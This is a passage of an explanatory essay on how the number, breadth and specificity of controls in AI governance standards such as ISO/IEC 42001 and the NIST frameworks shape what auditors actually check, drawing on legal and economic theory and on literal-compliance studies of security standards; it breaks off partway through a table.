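# How the number and breadth of controls in AI standards affect which risks get checked

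## What a control catalog is and how catalogs differ in size

A control catalog is a standard's numbered list of controls, and a control is an action or safeguard that the standard asks an organization to have in place. A written policy can be a control. So can a procedure for reporting incidents, a round of tests before a release, or a lock on a server room. Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) work through these lists to show customers and regulators that they manage the risks, and auditors use the same lists to check them. (The word has nothing to do with steering an AI model, although a particular control may ask for a way to switch one off.)

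Catalogs vary widely in size. The main international standard for managing AI has 38 controls, an industry catalog for AI in the cloud has 247, and the US government's catalog for computer security has more than a thousand entries. This difference is usually called granularity. A fine-grained catalog divides its subject into many narrow controls, while a coarse one uses a few broad ones. Granularity matters because auditors mostly check what the catalog lists, but it isn't obvious which kind is better. A broad control covers more, but it may be easier to pass without doing much. Narrow controls are more specific, but an auditor who has hundreds of them may have little time for each.

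### From the text of a standard to an auditor's finding

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, is a convenient standard for following a single control. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it as a management-system standard, so certification covers how an organization runs its processes, not what its product does. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, treats this as the standard's defining feature and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the firms that sell or use them.

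The standard defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". A note adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a control can be in place and have no effect on the risk.

The controls are listed in Annex A, whose full text is also in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition. Control A.6.2.4, for example, calls for the organization to "define and document verification and validation measures" for its AI system and to specify criteria for using them. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job people want it to do. Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications and wants a certificate.

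The lender starts with a risk assessment. It might list the risk that the model wrongly turns down applicants from a particular region. The lender then works out what that would mean for itself, the applicants and society, estimates a realistic likelihood where it can, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it also wrote.

Next it decides how to treat each risk and which controls the treatment needs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, describes how the company StackAware did this for its use of ChatGPT. StackAware accepted some risk. It passed part of its copyright risk to OpenAI, which promises to indemnify customers, and reduced the risk of leaking sensitive information by telling staff to opt out of model training wherever possible. It then applied every control in Annex A.

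An organization first determines the controls it needs, then compares them with Annex A to verify that it has left out nothing necessary. It may skip listed controls and add or design others, but it must produce a Statement of Applicability that lists the controls it applies and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, gives the example of a control that is critical for a firm with credit-decision models but out of scope for a team that only uses AI to search internal documents. According to the guide, auditors will record a finding if an exclusion lacks a credible rationale. Our lender could hardly justify excluding A.6.2.4, so it keeps that control.

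Then the lender implements the control, monitors whether it works and keeps evidence. For A.6.2.4, the natural evidence is a test plan, which might specify a set of past applications, a measure of accuracy and a minimum score.

The standard requires internal audits at planned intervals, and an outside certification body conducts its own audits. Certification bodies have their own rules, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes as covering auditors' competence in AI, audit planning and documentation. An audit is defined as obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against criteria. The auditor finds conformity if a requirement is met and nonconformity if it is not. After a nonconformity, the lender must correct the problem, look for its cause and check whether similar problems exist elsewhere. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance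 audit every year.

The lender passes A.6.2.4 if it has a test plan with criteria, and fails if it has no plan. The control's wording doesn't list any tests or set a threshold. A plan to check average accuracy on a hundred old applications would meet it, and so would a plan to compare error rates across regions and income groups, but only the second, more demanding plan would be likely to catch the risk that the lender wrote down at the start.

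Other parts of the standard narrow this gap. The lender has to monitor the effectiveness of its controls, a neighboring control requires it to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, and the internal audit has to cover whether the management system is "effectively implemented". An exacting auditor can use those phrases to demand a lot, but the lender wrote most of the requirements itself. The standard also includes about 25 pages of guidance on how to carry out its four pages of controls, but an organization need not justify in its Statement of Applicability which parts of the guidance it followed.

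A control is trivially satisfied when an organization can pass it with evidence that has little to do with the risk. Whether this is true of A.6.2.4 depends a good deal on the auditor.

Catalogs that are not management-system standards follow the same path with less paperwork. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* describes the Cloud Security Alliance's version as four steps: scope the systems, select the controls, implement them, and assess the result.

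### Number, breadth, specificity and testability

People who argue about granularity tend to conflate four properties: the number of controls in the catalog, the breadth of each control, its specificity (how exactly it states what the organization must do), and whether anyone can test it. Each can change without the others changing.

The number of controls is the easiest measure of a catalog's size to misread. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has five controls on documenting the resources behind an AI system. Three of them have the same wording except for the type of resource, which is data, tooling, or system and computing. One control covers all of verification and validation. If ISO and IEC merged the five resource controls into one, the annex would have 34 controls instead of 38, but organizations would still have to do the same work.

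A list can also be long because its subject is large. For example, SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has separate families of controls for maintenance, personnel security, and physical and environmental protection. Roughly, the number of controls is the size of the subject divided by the average breadth of a control, so a longer list may have narrower controls or cover a larger subject.

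Specificity is different from breadth, because a control can be narrow and still vague. One suggestion in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, is to "include relevant AI Actors" when identifying a system's risks. ("AI Actors" are the people and organizations with an active role in building or running the system.) This suggestion concerns only one step of one process. Even so, it is unclear who is relevant or whether one email counts as including them.

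Measure 2.6 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the main part of the agency's general framework for managing AI risk, covers all of safety. It calls for regular evaluation, a demonstration that the system is safe and can fail safely, and residual risk within the organization's tolerance. It also lists things the safety metrics should reflect, such as robustness and response times after a failure. This is about as broad as a control can be, yet it specifies more than the narrow suggestion about AI Actors does.

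Whether a control can be tested is separate from all of these. The Generative AI Profile suggests that organizations "establish terms of use and terms of service", which anybody can check in a minute by looking at a website. NIST links the suggestion to dangerous, violent or hateful content, among other risks. Terms of service do give a company grounds for closing an abuser's account, but they don't change what the model produces, so a company can satisfy this control while doing almost nothing to prevent hateful output. A reliable verdict on Measure 2.6, by contrast, would be very useful, but the entry contains no procedure that would lead two auditors to the same answer about whether somebody has "demonstrated" safety.

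Some entries fall in between, where the auditor can test the form but not the substance. For example, the Profile also suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance and reviewing them before approving a deployment. An auditor can check whether a threshold exists and whether the system met it, but the organization decides what the threshold is.

It also matters what the auditor tests. An auditor can check some controls by reading a document, but others would need a behavioral test, in which the auditor runs the model and judges what it does. In Annex A, 25 of the 38 controls require the organization to document something, sometimes along with doing it. Under the data quality control, for instance, the organization must write down its requirements for data and use data that meet them.

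A catalog's coverage is the share of risks on a given list that at least one of its controls addresses, so the figure depends on the list. NIST built the Generative AI Profile around 12 risks it chose, including false output that a model presents confidently, leaks of personal data, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The Profile should therefore look thorough when measured against NIST's 12 risks, but it would presumably look patchy against a list that gave half its space to future systems.

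### The sizes of current catalogs

Most of the counts below come from the issuing bodies' own documents. Annex A has nine groups of controls but ten objectives, because the group on the AI system life cycle has two. Commentators, including Dhiman, usually describe it as 38 controls under nine objectives.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has four functions, which split into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Govern has 19 subcategories, Map has 18, Measure has 22 and Manage has 13. NIST is revising the framework, so these numbers may change.

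The Generative AI Profile groups its suggested actions under those subcategories. Govern 1.3, for example, has seven actions, the second of which is labeled GV-1.3-002. Some subcategories have none. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* gives the total as "just over 200 actions".

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, many of which cover general cloud security. The updated version has 247, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026).

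The vendor SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Rev 4 vs Rev 5* counts 1,196 controls and control enhancements in SP 800-53 after an update in August 2025. An enhancement is an optional strengthening of a control. For example, SI-02(07) is the seventh enhancement of SI-02. The total is probably somewhat inflated, because *NIST SP 800‑53 R5 Control Families*, a page by another vendor, ComplianceForge, notes that an earlier total of 1,189 included controls that NIST had since withdrawn.

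| Catalog | Size | What kind of thing an entry is | What one entry asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A (2023) | 38 controls in 9 groups | A requirement that the organization applies or justifies leaving out | Define and document how to verify and validate the AI system (A.6.2.4) |
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | 72 subcategories in 19 categories | An outcome to reach, voluntary | Evaluate the system regularly for safety risks and demonstrate that it is safe (Measure 2.6) |
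| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | 12 risks, just over 200 actions | A suggested step, voluntary | Set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deployment (GV-1.3-002) |
| AI Controls Matrix (2025; version 1.1, 2026) | 243 control objectives, then 247, in 18 domains | A security objective, with audit guidelines | Store model files in a secure format (MDS-13) |
| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5 (2020; updated 2025) | About 1,196 controls and enhancements in 20 families | A security or privacy requirement, often with a value for the organization to fill in | Limit the number of failed logon attempts in a row (AC-7) |

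SP 800-53's count is about thirty times Annex A's, but that doesn't make it thirty times as fine-grained. Bregkou calls the two NIST documents on AI "risk frameworks, not control catalogs", and NIST warns that the actions in the AI RMF are not a checklist. People still compare them with control catalogs, usually with a mapping, which is a table that links the entries of one document to those of another.

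Mappings between catalogs show how poorly their controls match as units. In NIST's mapping of the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, subcategory Govern 4.2, on documenting and communicating risks, corresponds to three controls and two clauses of the standard's main text. In Bregkou's mapping, ISO/IEC 42001 fully matches 145 of the matrix's 247 entries. The standard has only 38 controls and some ten pages of other requirements, so many of its sentences must each count for several of the matrix's entries. NIST cautions about its SP 800-53 mappings that such analysis can be subjective and that a link in a table doesn't establish equivalence.

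An auditor's list of controls can be much shorter than the catalog it comes from. NIST publishes baselines for SP 800-53, which are starting selections for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022) counted 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high, which is still under a third of the catalog. NIST also publishes a companion volume of assessment procedures and updates it alongside the controls, so auditors don't have to rely only on the wording of each entry.

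A catalog's size matters only if it changes which problems auditors find. That depends partly on whether organizations can pass broad controls too easily, as the lender could with a thin test plan, and partly on whether long lists lead auditors to check hundreds of entries without examining any closely. For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers never planned for, it also depends on whether either a short, broad list or a long one covers what the model actually does.

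## Theory: why the size of a control changes what is checked

Lawyers and economists were working on a version of this problem long before anyone wrote a standard for AI. They wanted to know how exactly a legislature or an agency should word its commands. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and drivers know in advance what breaks it. A law that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed is, in legal terminology, a standard, and a court works out afterwards what was reasonable. (To keep it apart from documents like ISO/IEC 42001, which are standards in another sense, it helps to call the legal kind an open standard.)

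Strictly speaking, this theory is about specificity, not size. It bears on size because exact wording tends to take more room.

### Rules and open standards

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, classified the costs and benefits of precise wording, and Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, loosely adapted their classification for government agencies. Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose an agency wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. It could bar people from flying commercial planes after they turn 60, bar anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or publish tables of disqualifying combinations of factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight.

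Diver compares these versions on transparency, accessibility and congruence. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the results the agency wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to match the agency's aim, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might be transparent and congruent, but they would be tedious to use.

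Compromises don't help much. An exception for healthy older pilots leaves open what counts as healthy. Listing factors such as alertness and experience in the "unreasonable risk" version makes it only slightly clearer unless the agency also says how to weigh them. Measure 2.6 in NIST's framework has this problem, since it doesn't specify how much robustness is enough.

The tables also show why exact catalogs get long. AI systems differ at least as much as pilots do. A loan model, a chatbot and a medical scanner need different tests, so a catalog that specified the right tests for each would have far more entries than one that requires "verification and validation measures".

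In Diver's account, more precise wording affects four kinds of cost:

- **Compliance.** People comply more, up to the point where they struggle to find the provision that applies to them.
- **Fit.** An exact rule will be wrong for cases its author didn't foresee. Vague wording invites misreadings instead, so precision may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication".
- **Writing.** The agency needs more information, and its members have to agree on where to draw the line.
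- **Application.** Disputes are fewer and easier to settle.

Because these costs fall on different people, Diver predicts that committees whose members disagree will favor vague formulas, which leave less to agree on, and that agencies with crowded dockets or large, scattered field staffs will favor bright lines. An international AI standard is subject to both pressures, since a committee writes it and auditors at many firms apply it. A documentation requirement suits both groups, because few committee members will object to it and any auditor can check it. This may partly explain why so many controls in Annex A require documentation, although a management-system standard would probably require a lot of it anyway. Such requirements reduce congruence, because a well-documented system can still be unsafe.

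Diver also sketches an experiment for measuring these properties, in which researchers would give the same hypothetical cases to a sample of the people a rule is meant for. Agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, agreement with the rule writer's intended answers would measure congruence, and response time would measure accessibility. Diver considered these proxies expensive, but they might be fairly cheap for a control catalog, since a few dozen auditors and a set of invented evidence files would be enough to start.

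Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how much detail a law contains from when somebody supplies that detail, either before people act or afterwards in court. The timing affects who has to do the work. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) summarizes Kaplow's argument as being that rules take more effort to set, while open standards shift the burden to whoever has to interpret them.

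Whether exact wording saves work overall therefore depends on how often the rule is used. Writing an exact rule takes extra work once, but users save time whenever they apply it. In an invented example, if exact wording took a committee 1,000 extra hours and saved two hours per audit, the time saved would equal the extra time spent after 500 audits.

Only uses before the rule goes out of date count, which is a serious limit for AI because a test threshold that suits this year's chatbots may need rewriting before it has been used many times. By this argument, exact controls are better for things that most organizations do and that change slowly, such as restricting access to servers, while open controls are better for evaluating new kinds of model.

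The case for open wording is weaker in certification than in court. A judge supplies the missing detail in an open legal standard, and the published ruling guides later cases. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organization supplies most of the detail itself, as the lender did with its test plan. Audit reports usually stay private, so one auditor's view of an adequate test plan doesn't help the next auditor. An open control may therefore never gain the settled meaning that precedent can give an open legal standard.

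Kaplow argues that more detailed rules are worthwhile when information is easy to obtain and harm varies a lot from case to case. For example, a complicated set of rules might govern which routes trucks may use for hazardous cargo. Most drivers rarely or never carry such cargo and can ignore the rules, while those who carry it regularly will learn them. Neither widespread noncompliance nor high spending on compliance proves that such rules are too complex. By the same reasoning, a catalog with hundreds of entries does little harm if each organization can quickly set aside the ones that don't apply.

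Auditors can't be so selective. Kaplow notes that the state may have to spend resources applying fine distinctions in case after case, even when they affect few people's behavior. If officials skip that work, the result is much the same as if the law had never made the distinctions. When people report on themselves, which is roughly what an organization does when it assembles evidence for an audit, extra precision also leads some of them to gather information only to work out how best to report what they did.

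Later theory identifies another advantage of open standards. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) points out that a regulator who waits to see what firms do can infer their costs and then set more appropriate requirements. An auditor who has read fifty test plans might informally do the same with control A.6.2.4.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the debate to frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. They recommend that governments start with high-level principles, because the risks are poorly understood and specific rules can lead to box-ticking, and probably become more specific over time. But they want regulators and third parties to oversee compliance closely, and they assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.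 These conditions are very different from those of a small lender that sees an auditor once a year. Schuett and colleagues also accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

### Multitask incentives

The legal theory mostly looks at one rule at a time, but the controls in a catalog take up the same people's hours. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of competition for effort. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and these efforts, t, have a personal cost C(t) to the worker and bring the employer a benefit B(t). The employer sees only noisy signals of the efforts and pays a wage that rises with those signals. The worker then chooses the efforts that maximize expected pay minus C(t), so B(t) affects the choice only where the signals track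 it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study the case in which C depends only on total effort, so the worker finds an hour equally burdensome whatever the task. A higher reward for one task then draws effort away from the others. Suppose a job consists of answering calls and training new colleagues, and the employer can count calls but can't observe the training. Any bonus has to depend on calls, so a bigger bonus means less training. The best contract may be a fixed wage, even though calls are easy to count and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the incentive for any one task should be.

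Their example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In certification, the certificate takes the place of the bonus, so an organization that wants one will work on whatever the auditor can verify. If the auditor can verify the terms of service but not how often the model produces hateful text, the organization will work on the terms of service. This happens with both short and long catalogs of controls. Additional controls make the problem worse if most of them are easy to check, but they help if they reveal something nobody measured before, such as a loan model's error rates by region.

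The same logic applies to auditors. If a certification body judges its auditors by completed worksheets, they will complete worksheets.

A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable amount of the unmeasured task anyway, and it's risky to count on this when the task is expensive safety testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, which suits audits better. One member of an audit team could check the documents while a colleague, with hours set aside for it, runs the model.

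### The compliance budget

Research on computer security describes the same limit less mathematically. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of complying, for themselves and for the company. The paper concludes that managers should treat willingness to comply like a financial budget, because staff will put only so much time and effort into security and each new demand uses some of it up.

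*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses. Half of the employees shared passwords to get quick access to systems, and 53% had put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB drives. One survey question described a team with an approaching deadline and a week's wait for access to restricted files. The most popular response, which 32.6% chose, was to email the whole archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option.

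The same paper criticizes security policies for being long lists of dos and don'ts, which most employees open only for their annual training. But neither study varied the length of a policy. People resorted to workarounds mainly because of the burden of particular measures, such as the week's wait. So the compliance budget is an argument against a high total burden, and forty onerous controls could exhaust the budget sooner than 240 trivial ones.

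The idea is also about employees rather than organizations or auditors, although it probably extends to them. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) describes the budget as a limit on organizations as well as users. In *Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development* (2021), every participant in an industrial case study reported a lack of time and resources for compliance requirements, and one of the challenges they described was deciding which to prioritize. For a catalog, the idea predicts that once the budget runs out, additional controls will displace others or get only nominal compliance. Staff will presumably drop the controls they find most annoying, which may well include important ones.

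### Illustration: a broad control with six elements

Suppose one broad control on testing covers six elements: average accuracy, error rates by region, error rates by income group, behavior on unusual inputs, drift over time, and a review by someone outside the team. Suppose also that each organization has done each element with probability 0.5, independently of the others.

If the auditor accepts evidence of any one element, an organization fails only if it has done none of the six. The chance of that is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, so 98.4% of organizations pass. If the auditor requires all six, only 1.6% pass. The control's subject and the organizations' behavior are the same in both cases, so the pass rule accounts for the whole difference. Breadth is harmful because it increases the effect of the pass rule. With one element, the two rules are the same and half of organizations pass. With two elements,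 75% pass under the lenient rule and 25% under the strict one, and with three, the rates are 87.5% and 12.5%.

A pass under the lenient rule is almost no evidence of how much an organization has done. Organizations have done three of the six elements on average, and those that pass have done 3.05. A pass under the strict rule is very informative, but an organization that lacks one element fails just like one that lacks all six.

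Splitting the control into six narrow ones would fix this, because the auditor would judge each element separately. Keeping the broad control and having the auditor record a separate finding for each element would give the same information without lengthening the catalog, as long as someone lists the elements.

Assuming independence exaggerates the gap, because organizations that run one kind of test are more likely to run others. In the extreme case where each organization runs either every test or none, half would pass under either rule.

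### Illustration: an auditor with 80 hours

Suppose an auditor has 80 hours and divides them equally among the controls. With 40 controls, each gets 120 minutes, and with 240, each gets 20. Each control has one hidden fault, and the auditor's chance of finding it in t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/τ), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. Here τ (tau) is the time needed to reach a 63% chance. In this example, τ is 60 minutes for a broad control and 10 for a narrow one, because a narrow control has less to look through.

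Then t/τ equals 2 for both lists, and the auditor finds 86% of the faults with either one. Splitting the same subject into more controls doesn't reduce the share of faults found if each control takes proportionally less work to check.

If each control also needs ten minutes of paperwork to request the evidence, open the files and write up the result, the paperwork takes less than seven hours with the short list but 40 hours with the long one, which is half the audit. Detection falls to 84% for the short list and 63% for the long one. The auditor would need about 87 hours for the short list and 120 for the long one to get back to 86%.

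A long list can also reduce the attention each control gets by adding subject matter. Suppose the 240 controls are each as broad as the original 40, so τ is 60 minutes for all of them.

| Assumptions | Faults found, 40 controls | Faults found, 240 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, no paperwork | 86% | 86% |
| Same subject, 10 minutes of paperwork per control | 84% | 63% |
| Same subject, 20 minutes of paperwork per control | 81% | 0% |
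| Long list covers six times the subject, no paperwork | 86% (35 faults) | 28% (68 faults) |
| Long list covers six times the subject, 10 minutes of paperwork | 84% (34 faults) | 15% (37 faults) |

With the added subject matter and no paperwork, the auditor misses most of the faults but still finds nearly twice as many as with the short list, because the first few minutes on a control are the most productive. Paperwork removes most of this gain. Even without paperwork, the longer list could be worse, because if the original 40 controls covered the most serious risks, the auditor's chance of finding a serious fault has fallen from 86% to 28%.

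Real catalogs are a mixture. The AI Controls Matrix, for instance, both divides AI more finely than Annex A and covers more subject matter.

### What the illustrations leave out

The most important omission is that risks are unequal, so a sensible auditor wouldn't divide the time equally. For the long list that covers the same subject, ten minutes of paperwork per control leaves 40 hours for real examination. If the auditor spends half of those hours on the 24 most important controls, each gets 50 minutes and the chance of finding its fault rises to 99%, while detection on the other 216 drops to 43%. That is probably a good trade, but the auditor has to know which 24 controls matter most and be allowed to skimp on the rest. Organizations may also learn which controls get less attention and neglect them.

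The values of τ are guesses too. A narrow control might take much more than a sixth of the time, because the auditor has to understand the whole system before judging any part of it. The formula also leaves out false alarms and disagreement between auditors. Studies of nursing-home inspectors are better evidence of how people work through long lists than any formula is.

If automated checks cut the paperwork from ten minutes to one, detection with the long list would recover from 63% to 85%. That reduction is realistic for some of the work. According to *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), earlier studies in the same series found that language models did routine legal review at least as well as human reviewers, and faster and more cheaply than junior lawyers.

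But software handles some controls much better than others. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites tax software as computational law's clearest success, because its inputs are mostly numbers and the legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic. A program can easily compute whether a system met a stated threshold, but judging whether the threshold was sensible requires interpretation. Language models can attempt that interpretation, but it's hard to know how well they do it. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent that checks texts against thirteen legal instruments from Canada and elsewhere, and there is no accepted benchmark for its output.

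Quick checks therefore make long lists of exact controls more attractive, but they could also shift effort further toward whatever is easy to verify, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The result depends largely on whether auditors spend the hours they save on the controls that need judgment.

Finally, both lists assume that every fault falls under some control. In the model, an auditor has no chance of finding a fault that doesn't, however the hours are divided. Some researchers argue that nobody can list the relevant behavior of a general-purpose AI model in advance.

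## Line-by-line readings of standards: what full compliance still allows

A fault can also remain when a control covers it, if an organization can comply with the control's wording without fixing the fault. To find such wording, security researchers have read standards line by line, imagined an organization that does exactly what each line requires and nothing more, and recorded what could still go wrong.

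### Three security standards read as checklists

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method. One of its motivating cases was the retailer Target, which auditors certified as meeting the credit card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach.

Six researchers read three US standards. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Publication 1075 protects federal tax information. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to anyone who stores or processes credit card data. CIP 007-6 is one of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards for the power grid.

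All six team members started with the IRS publication, each working alone. They logged every phrase that could lead to poor security if followed as written. For each problem logged, the others recorded whether they had also found it and whether they agreed that it was a problem, and the team kept only the problems that everyone accepted. Their agreement in finding problems was 0.815 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They split into smaller groups for the other two standards, and agreement stayed at about 0.8. They also rated the likelihood and severity of each problem and combined the ratings in a risk matrix adapted from the US Army's.

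The result was a list of 148 "security concerns" that perfect compliance would leave in place.

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Concerns per 100 controls | Rated high or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 26 | 15 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 5 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 27 | 5 |

Stevens and colleagues judged the NERC standard the strongest of the three, partly because it had the fewest concerns. Relative to its length, though, it had about as many as the IRS publication, while PCI DSS, the longest, had far fewer than either. This is weak evidence in favor of long lists. If PCI DSS has narrower controls, each one has less room for a problem, and any standard could lower its rate of concerns by splitting its controls without changing what organizations have to do. The three standards also cover different subjects.

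### Vague controls and outdated ones

The team sorted the concerns by root cause. Seventy-six were under-defined processes, where a control leaves out instructions that a secure implementation needs. Another 45 were data vulnerabilities, where following the standard would create the conditions for a breach. Another 24 were ambiguous specifications, which people could interpret differently, sometimes unsafely. The last three were unenforceable controls, such as physical security requirements that nobody could realistically apply to staff who work from home.

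About two-thirds of the concerns were under-defined or ambiguous, many because of loose wording. The IRS publication calls for a review of access policy after any "significant change" but does not define "significant" or specify who should do the review. A recruiter with no security training could do the review, or the organization could decide that no change was ever significant. PCI DSS requires organizations to fix the weaknesses that a penetration test (a simulated attack) reveals, but sets no deadline. Seven of the 21 NERC concerns involved terms such as "when feasible".

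The root causes don't line up neatly with vagueness, however, because some concerns came from controls that were too exact or had gone out of date:

- One PCI DSS control restricts CGI scripts, an old way of running programs on a web server, but many newer kinds of application can reach the same card data. The researchers filed this under ambiguous specification, even though they described the control as "overly narrow".
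- Another limits the disclosure of internal network addresses by firewalls and routers. It leaves out other sources of the same information, such as internal documents that a search engine has indexed.
- The IRS publication requires staff to check the destruction of every third piece of electronic media. An auditor can verify this easily, but it gives a small memory stick the same weight as a large server drive.
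- The same publication required passwords to expire, which encourages people to write them down next to their computers. An organization with no standard at all might have made a better choice.

The password rule is in Section 9, which accounts for 40 of the publication's 81 concerns. The IRS had copied that section from older versions of NIST's SP 800-53 and left it unchanged while NIST updated its catalog twice. Exact controls are therefore hard to maintain in more than one place, because every document that borrows them needs updating too.

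Some concerns were about what the standard applied to, more than how vague or precise its wording was. PCI DSS covered only the part of a network that held card data, so an organization could pass with no security anywhere else, which would give attackers a place to start. The working group for the next version changed this. Two of the audit checks, on wireless scanning and automated monitoring, applied only to organizations that had those safeguards, so an organization worried about failing could choose not to install them.

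### What the experts confirmed

Four compliance experts judged 49 of the 148 concerns. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. "Confirmed" meant the expert had seen the problem or its consequences in a real organization, and "plausible" meant it could well occur somewhere.

These totals combine very different results for the individual standards. Two officials from New York City's cybersecurity agency confirmed 17 of 20 concerns about the IRS publication, and an experienced assessor confirmed 18 of 20 about PCI DSS. The expert on the NERC standard, who had helped write that family of standards, confirmed only one of nine concerns, found seven plausible and rejected one. The expert also confirmed a broader trend, that the standard doesn't name who is responsible for each task. The team deliberately weighted the review toward serious concerns, so the 94% that experts confirmed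 or found plausible isn't an estimate for the whole list.

The New York officials rejected a concern about protecting the names of a taxpayer's spouse and dependents, because the city always encrypts entire tax records. The publication doesn't require that, so the concern still applies to the text, even though at least one organization had solved the problem anyway. One of the New York officials and the NERC expert both found it hard to imagine an organization that followed the standard and did nothing else. Yet the NERC expert had also audited facilities that did only what the standard required.

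A literal reading probably exaggerates the danger at a typical organization but describes it fairly well at the least careful ones. It also finds only defects. The study didn't count the breaches that the three standards prevent, so it can't show whether a standard is worth having.

### The same method applied to AI frameworks

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, applied the method to three AI documents: NIST's AI RMF, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist. Five researchers listed 136 concerns, and four experts reviewed a sample of them.

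The NIST material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, the UK toolkit recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias, and ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" privacy protection. By the paper's counts, 93 of the 136 concerns (68%) were under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications, the same share as in the older security standards.

A control can become easier to audit without becoming more useful. For example, the toolkit advises organizations to consult their data protection officer about the legal basis for processing data. The researchers first judged this unenforceable, but the experts persuaded them that an organization could document the consultation. An auditor can check that the document exists, but the consultation it records could have lasted only five minutes.

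Madhavan and colleagues went further than Stevens and colleagues by turning their ratings into scores. Each concern gets a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and its risk score is the product of the two. A likely, critical concern scores 4 × 3 = 12. The Risk Severity Index (RSI) is the average over all n concerns in a document:

RSI = (risk score 1 + risk score 2 + … + risk score n) / n

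NIST's framework scored 10.54 out of 20, the UK toolkit 10.10 and ALTAI 9.21. Each score is the average severity of the problems found in the document, so finding additional trivial problems lowers the score and makes the document look better.

The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) is the source of the paper's most striking claims:

CSGP = 100 × (concerns rated high or extremely high risk) / (all concerns found)

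The paper reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed," its term for defects that the researchers found in the document and rated as serious. The percentage is the share of all the defects they found that they rated this way. It doesn't show that the framework deals with only 31% of AI risks, because the calculation leaves out the risks that the framework handles well.

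CSGP can also rise when a standard improves. The researchers rated 19 of the 30 concerns about the UK toolkit as high or extremely high, and the other 11 as medium. If the regulator fixed all 11 medium concerns, the toolkit's CSGP would rise from 63% to 100%.

That 63% differs from the 80% the paper reports. None of the published percentages follow from the table of concerns by risk level in the February 2025 version. That table also lists 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for NIST, but the paper's detailed discussion reverses these totals. The discussion is probably right, since its counts by root cause add up to its totals. The table below uses the discussion's numbers.

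| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share that follows from these counts | Published CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
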